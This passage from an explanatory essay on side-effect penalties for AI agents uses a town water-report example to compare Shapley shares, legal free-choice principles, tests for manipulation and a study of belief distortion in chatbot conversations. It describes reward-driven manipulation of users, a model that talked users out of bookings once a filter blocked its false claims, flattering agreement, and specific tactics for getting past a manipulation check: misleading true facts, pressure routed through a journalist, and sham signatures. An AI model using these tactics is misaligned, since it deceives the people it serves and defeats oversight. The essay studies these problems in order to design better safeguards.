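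Across 8,728 alternative actions, the researchers measured the effect through the clinician and the effect through the AI separately. The two effects didn't add up to the joint effect, and the discrepancy reached 95%. The Shapley shares did add up to it, as the formula guarantees.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to an agent that only gives advice. A language model told two simulated robots what to fetch and where to take it. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the model sent it to a different destination. Yet the model's share of the effect was zero, because it could change the grid only through the robots. If a designer divided effects among those who carry them out, the town's agent would also get a share of zero, and scapegoating would return. The equal split avoids this by treating the report as a separate contribution.

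### What happens to the scores when a share counts

Suppose that no answer has any effect without both the agent and the town, so that half of each human reaction counts.

| Output (invented figures, λ = 0.5) | Human reaction | Half of it | Score with half counted | Score with every reaction counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 20 | 10 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Weak answer | 3 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2 |
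| Discouraging answer | 1 | 0.5 | 9.25 | 9 |
| Rebuilding answer | 100 | 50 | −10.5 | −35.5 |

The full answer now scores higher than the blank page and the weak answer, and rebuilding still scores lowest. But the discouraging answer scores well above the full answer, and no other share would reverse that order. If the agent bears a fraction $s$ of each reaction, the full answer trails the discouraging one by $9.5s$ points. The two answers have the same task reward and the same footprint, so any penalty that grows with the reaction favours the answer that provokes less of it. Below a share of about 0.10, rebuilding scores highest.

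The ranking can change if the town would have acted without the agent. Suppose it would have made 12 of the 20 units of repairs anyway. The penalty then counts half of the remaining 8, and the full answer scores 7.5. The discouraging answer prevents 11 units of work, so the penalty counts 5.5 and the answer scores 6.75. The full answer now scores higher, but only because the town already intended to do most of the work. If the town would have done less than 10.5 units by itself, the discouraging answer scores higher again. The expected-reaction rule switches at the same point.

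The sign matters here too, so the designer has to use the absolute size of the agent's contribution in the penalty. Preventing 11 units of work is a contribution of −5.5, and putting that number directly into the penalty would give the agent 2.75 points for stopping the repairs.

The agent's share also depends on how the designer divides the town into players. It is half if the whole town is one player, but a tenth if the town is nine players, such as the council, the treasury and the contractor, who are all indispensable. With a share of a tenth, the rebuilding answer scores 9.5, the discouraging answer 9.45 and the full answer 8.5. An agent facing this penalty would gain by routing its plan through more committees. The Shapley formula doesn't specify how many players a town contains, and the number of groups to compare doubles with each added player.

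### A free choice as a break in the chain

When courts decide whether someone is responsible for what another person did next, they rarely calculate shares of responsibility. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described the principle behind many of these decisions in *Causation in the Law* (1959). A free, deliberate and informed act by a second person normally breaks the causal chain, so the first person did not cause what followed.

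In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are dying down, another man, acting independently, pours petrol on them and the forest burns. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest fire, but that the first man would have caused it if an ordinary breeze had spread the flames. The forest would still be standing if either man had done nothing, so comparing each man's act with inaction doesn't distinguish between them.

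An act doesn't break the chain of causation if the person acted under a threat, by mistake, or without being able to understand what they were doing. This answers Turner's question about the vase broken at gunpoint, since the threatened person didn't choose freely, as someone acting on a whim does.

In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle even to a death. It quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another adult, who injected himself and died. The judges reasoned that the man who died had made a free and informed decision to inject himself. On this view, an agent that gives a council an accurate plan doesn't cause the digging, however predictable it was.

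Hart and Honoré thought that someone who talks another person into a crime, and so gives that person a reason to commit it, could be responsible even without causing the crime in the way a push causes a fall. So a designer who follows their account closely would still have to decide how to handle advice.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that one person can cause another's voluntary act. He argued that the more predictable a person's response is, the less it breaks the causal chain, whether or not the response is free. If a capable agent can forecast the council's vote almost perfectly, then on Feinberg's view it would be responsible for much of what the council freely does, and it would again have an incentive to discourage people.

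Courts also make exceptions when someone had a duty to guard against other people's choices. In a 1948 English case, a decorator left a house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in. The court held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely. The town's agent would be in a similar position if it printed the valves' access codes in a public report.

Other critics doubt that the principle decides cases. They suspect that judges first decide who should be liable and then describe the intervening act as free or unfree to support that result. The principle also treats the causal chain as either broken or unbroken, even though freedom comes in degrees. A council that votes after a month of debate, but with an election approaching and only one expert to consult, is neither fully free nor fully unfree.

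### Tests for manipulation

To apply the principle, a designer must be able to recognize influence that leaves people less than free. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review other researchers' definitions of manipulation and find that these rely on four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They describe their work as an attempt to characterize the negative side effects that AI systems have on people's minds. Each of the four features is hard to apply in the town.

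An agent has an incentive to influence people if changing their behaviour can raise its reward. Almost any version of the town's agent has this incentive, so testing for it can't distinguish an honest report from a misleading one. The test is more useful to a designer choosing the reward.

Intent is a narrower criterion. Carroll and colleagues count influence as intended if the system seems to reason or plan about how the influence will serve some objective. This criterion excludes accidents, but testing for intent may require access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which researchers often can't read. It could also miss a discouraging tone that training has reinforced without any planning by the agent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring intent from the designers, the purpose of the product, the user, or the foreseeable effects. Using foreseeable effects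 would cover the discouraging tone, but also the predictable effects of an honest report.

Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that when people know about the influence, it is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. But Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, point out that a guilt trip can manipulate someone openly.

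Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off overall without it. By this definition, the discouraging answer counts as harmless when compared with saying nothing, because the town is hardly worse off. Choosing a better comparison reopens a dispute about values. Carroll and colleagues expect that drawing the line between harmful and beneficial influence will be politically fraught in realistic cases.

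The table applies three simple questions to five things the town's agent might do.

| What the agent does | Do readers know how it is influencing them? | Are their beliefs accurate? | Do they have an acceptable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a plain report | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exaggerates next year's repair bill | No | No | Yes |
| Buries true findings under true but gloomy ones | No | Partly | Yes |
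| Openly makes councillors feel guilty, using accurate facts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threatens to cut off the hospital's water | Yes | Yes | No |

No single question identifies every bad case, and the questions have the same answers for the guilt trip as for the plain report. A designer could avoid this problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, as some researchers have proposed. Carroll and colleagues reply that a tutoring system would then count as manipulative for choosing the order of maths exercises to help students learn. In the town example, the proposal would amount to going back to counting every reaction.

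### Scores when only unfree reactions count

Suppose the designer can nevertheless reliably tell which of people's reactions are free. The penalty then covers the agent's direct effects and anything people do or fail to do because the agent misled or pressured them.

| Output (invented figures, λ = 0.5) | Reaction that counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blank output | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer | 0 | 9.5 |
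| Weak answer | 0 | 3.5 |
| Discouraging answer | 19 units of repairs that misled readers don't make | 0 |
| Rebuilding answer | 100 units of work that a misled council orders | −35.5 |

The full answer scores highest by 6 points. Unlike the expected-reaction rule, this rule also works when the findings are surprising. If the agent finds twice as many leaks as anyone suspected and the town freely decides to mend them all, the full answer still scores 9.5. The score is the same if the council reads a plain report and turns it down, so the agent has no reason to press for a different vote.

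The scores in the table depend on several decisions about what "misled" means. The weak answer gets 3.5 only if the agent says it covers just the visible leaks. If the agent presents it as complete, the missing 17 units of repairs also count and the answer scores −5. The blank page gets 0 because saying nothing isn't misleading. A designer who thought the agent owed the town an answer might count the 20 missing units, and the blank page would then score −10.

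To get the figure of 19 for the discouraging answer, the designer must also know what people would have done after a plain report. Calculating the penalty therefore still requires a prediction, but only when the agent has misled someone.

The agent can still score highly by making an honest case for rebuilding. If the council studies accurate accounts of both options and decides to rebuild, its choice is free and the agent scores 14.5. That decision may well be right, but the agent scores 5 points more for winning the argument than for giving the full answer, so it still has a reason to argue for the larger project by every permitted means. A path-specific objective would remove those 5 points because it doesn't reward the agent for the town's response.

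### How an agent could exploit the classification

Under this rule, someone must decide whether a reaction was free before its size matters much. The rebuilding answer scores 14.5 if the council's decision was free and −35.5 if it wasn't, although the pipes, money and crews are the same in both cases. Misclassifying the decision can therefore shift the score by 50 points.

At first sight, even a poor check would be enough. Suppose it detects improper pressure with probability $q$ and never objects to an honest report. The expected score for a misleading rebuilding answer is

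$$15 - 0.5 - 50q = 14.5 - 50q,$$

which is lower than the full answer's 9.5 as long as $q$ is above 0.1. A check that catches one attempt in ten would therefore make misleading the council a bad bet, on average.

But training doesn't hold $q$ fixed. The agent can try many ways of making the same case, and it earns more reward for those the check misses. If the check catches one style of writing only 2% of the time, rebuilding scores 13.5 on average, and training will push the agent towards that style. Something similar happened in the ticket-booking experiment, where a filter stopped the model's false claims and the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

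The agent could get past the check in many ways. It could choose true statements that leave a false impression. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a friend about real, recent plane crashes to keep them from boarding a plane. The agent could also frighten a journalist who then frightens the council, so that the check would find nothing wrong in the agent's messages to the council. Or it could ask every councillor to sign a statement that they had read and understood the report. The signatures would look like evidence of an informed decision even if nobody had understood the report.

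False beliefs that the agent didn't create are another difficulty. Suppose half the council already believes a rumour that the old pipes are poisonous. If the penalty counts reactions based on the rumour, the agent has a reason to correct it, but also a reason to withhold useful advice from anyone who might believe it. If the penalty doesn't count them, the agent can rely on the rumour to win support for a new network without repeating it.

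Errors in the other direction make the agent too cautious. If the check wrongly flags the full answer with probability $p$, and then counts the whole reaction, the answer's expected score falls to $9.5 - 10p$. The discouraging answer scores $9.5 - 9.5q$, where $q$ is now the chance that the check catches it. The full answer scores higher only if $p$ is less than $0.95q$. That would be hard to guarantee, because an honest report on a serious problem is often alarming and people act on it quickly, while a dull one that puts readers off gives people little reason to investigate.

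### How developers weigh harm done through users

AI companies already distinguish between what a model does and what people do with its help, but they use the distinction to guide the model's judgement rather than as a term in a formula. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training.

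The chapter *Avoiding harm* generally treats harms Claude causes directly as worse than harms it facilitates through a third party's free actions. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unprompted than for what somebody asked it to do. The chapter compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

This resembles a partial charge, since harm through a person's free action counts, but for less. Unlike the penalties considered so far, it applies to harm rather than change. Useful repairs would not count against giving the full answer, so Claude would have no reason to discourage them. But Claude has to judge which effects are harmful and which actions are free, and the text gives no number for how much less a facilitated harm should count.

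OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, deals with the two kinds of effect separately. In its 2025 text, OpenAI tells an assistant to look for unwanted side effects and minimize them before acting. The examples, such as modifying a file or sending an email, are all direct effects of what the assistant does. Elsewhere, OpenAI says that users have the right to make their own decisions, even ones that turn out badly for them, though the assistant may warn them or suggest something safer.

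### People who acted on distorted judgments

Anthropic researchers have also tried to measure how often people act on judgments that an AI has distorted, which is close to what a free-choice penalty would have to detect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

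Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince this person that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking economic needs above the forest without misleading them about the facts. Or the person might understand the facts and want to protect the forest, but submit a public comment, drafted by the AI, that fails to express that wish. Hart and Honoré's test would cover the false belief fairly easily. The drafted comment is harder to cover, because the person chose to send it.

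One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest for their potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions, on a scale from none to severe. If it rated the potential moderate or severe, it also checked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as the user regretting something they had done or acting on a false belief. Over 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating.

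Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers found signs that beliefs had actually been distorted in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in the sample) and actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). They found no cases of distorted value judgments. Some users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or prepared public announcements as a result. Others had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

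Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound. They looked at one conversation at a time, so they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it there. The figures leave out anyone who followed bad advice and never came back, and most people who never realized they had been misled. The rates also describe only one company's users, and most of the conversations were not about anything like a town's budget. Moderate or severe potential for distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software.

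Rates this low would make a penalty hard to apply. If a check wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in a hundred, it would raise about 21 false alarms for each real case of distorted belief. An agent penalized for all of them would learn to avoid the subjects that set off the check, including some that people need help with.

The distortions also rarely involved the kind of trick that a check might be designed to catch. Outright fabrication was uncommon. The most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what users already believed. Users often asked for this agreement, or asked the AI to tell them what to do. Sharma and colleagues sensibly stress that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, so a check can't treat every reader who obeys the AI as unfree.

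Asking people whether they felt misled would help only in some cases. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average, as were those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret. A check trained on users' approval would therefore detect people who had changed their minds but miss those who still believed what the AI had told them.
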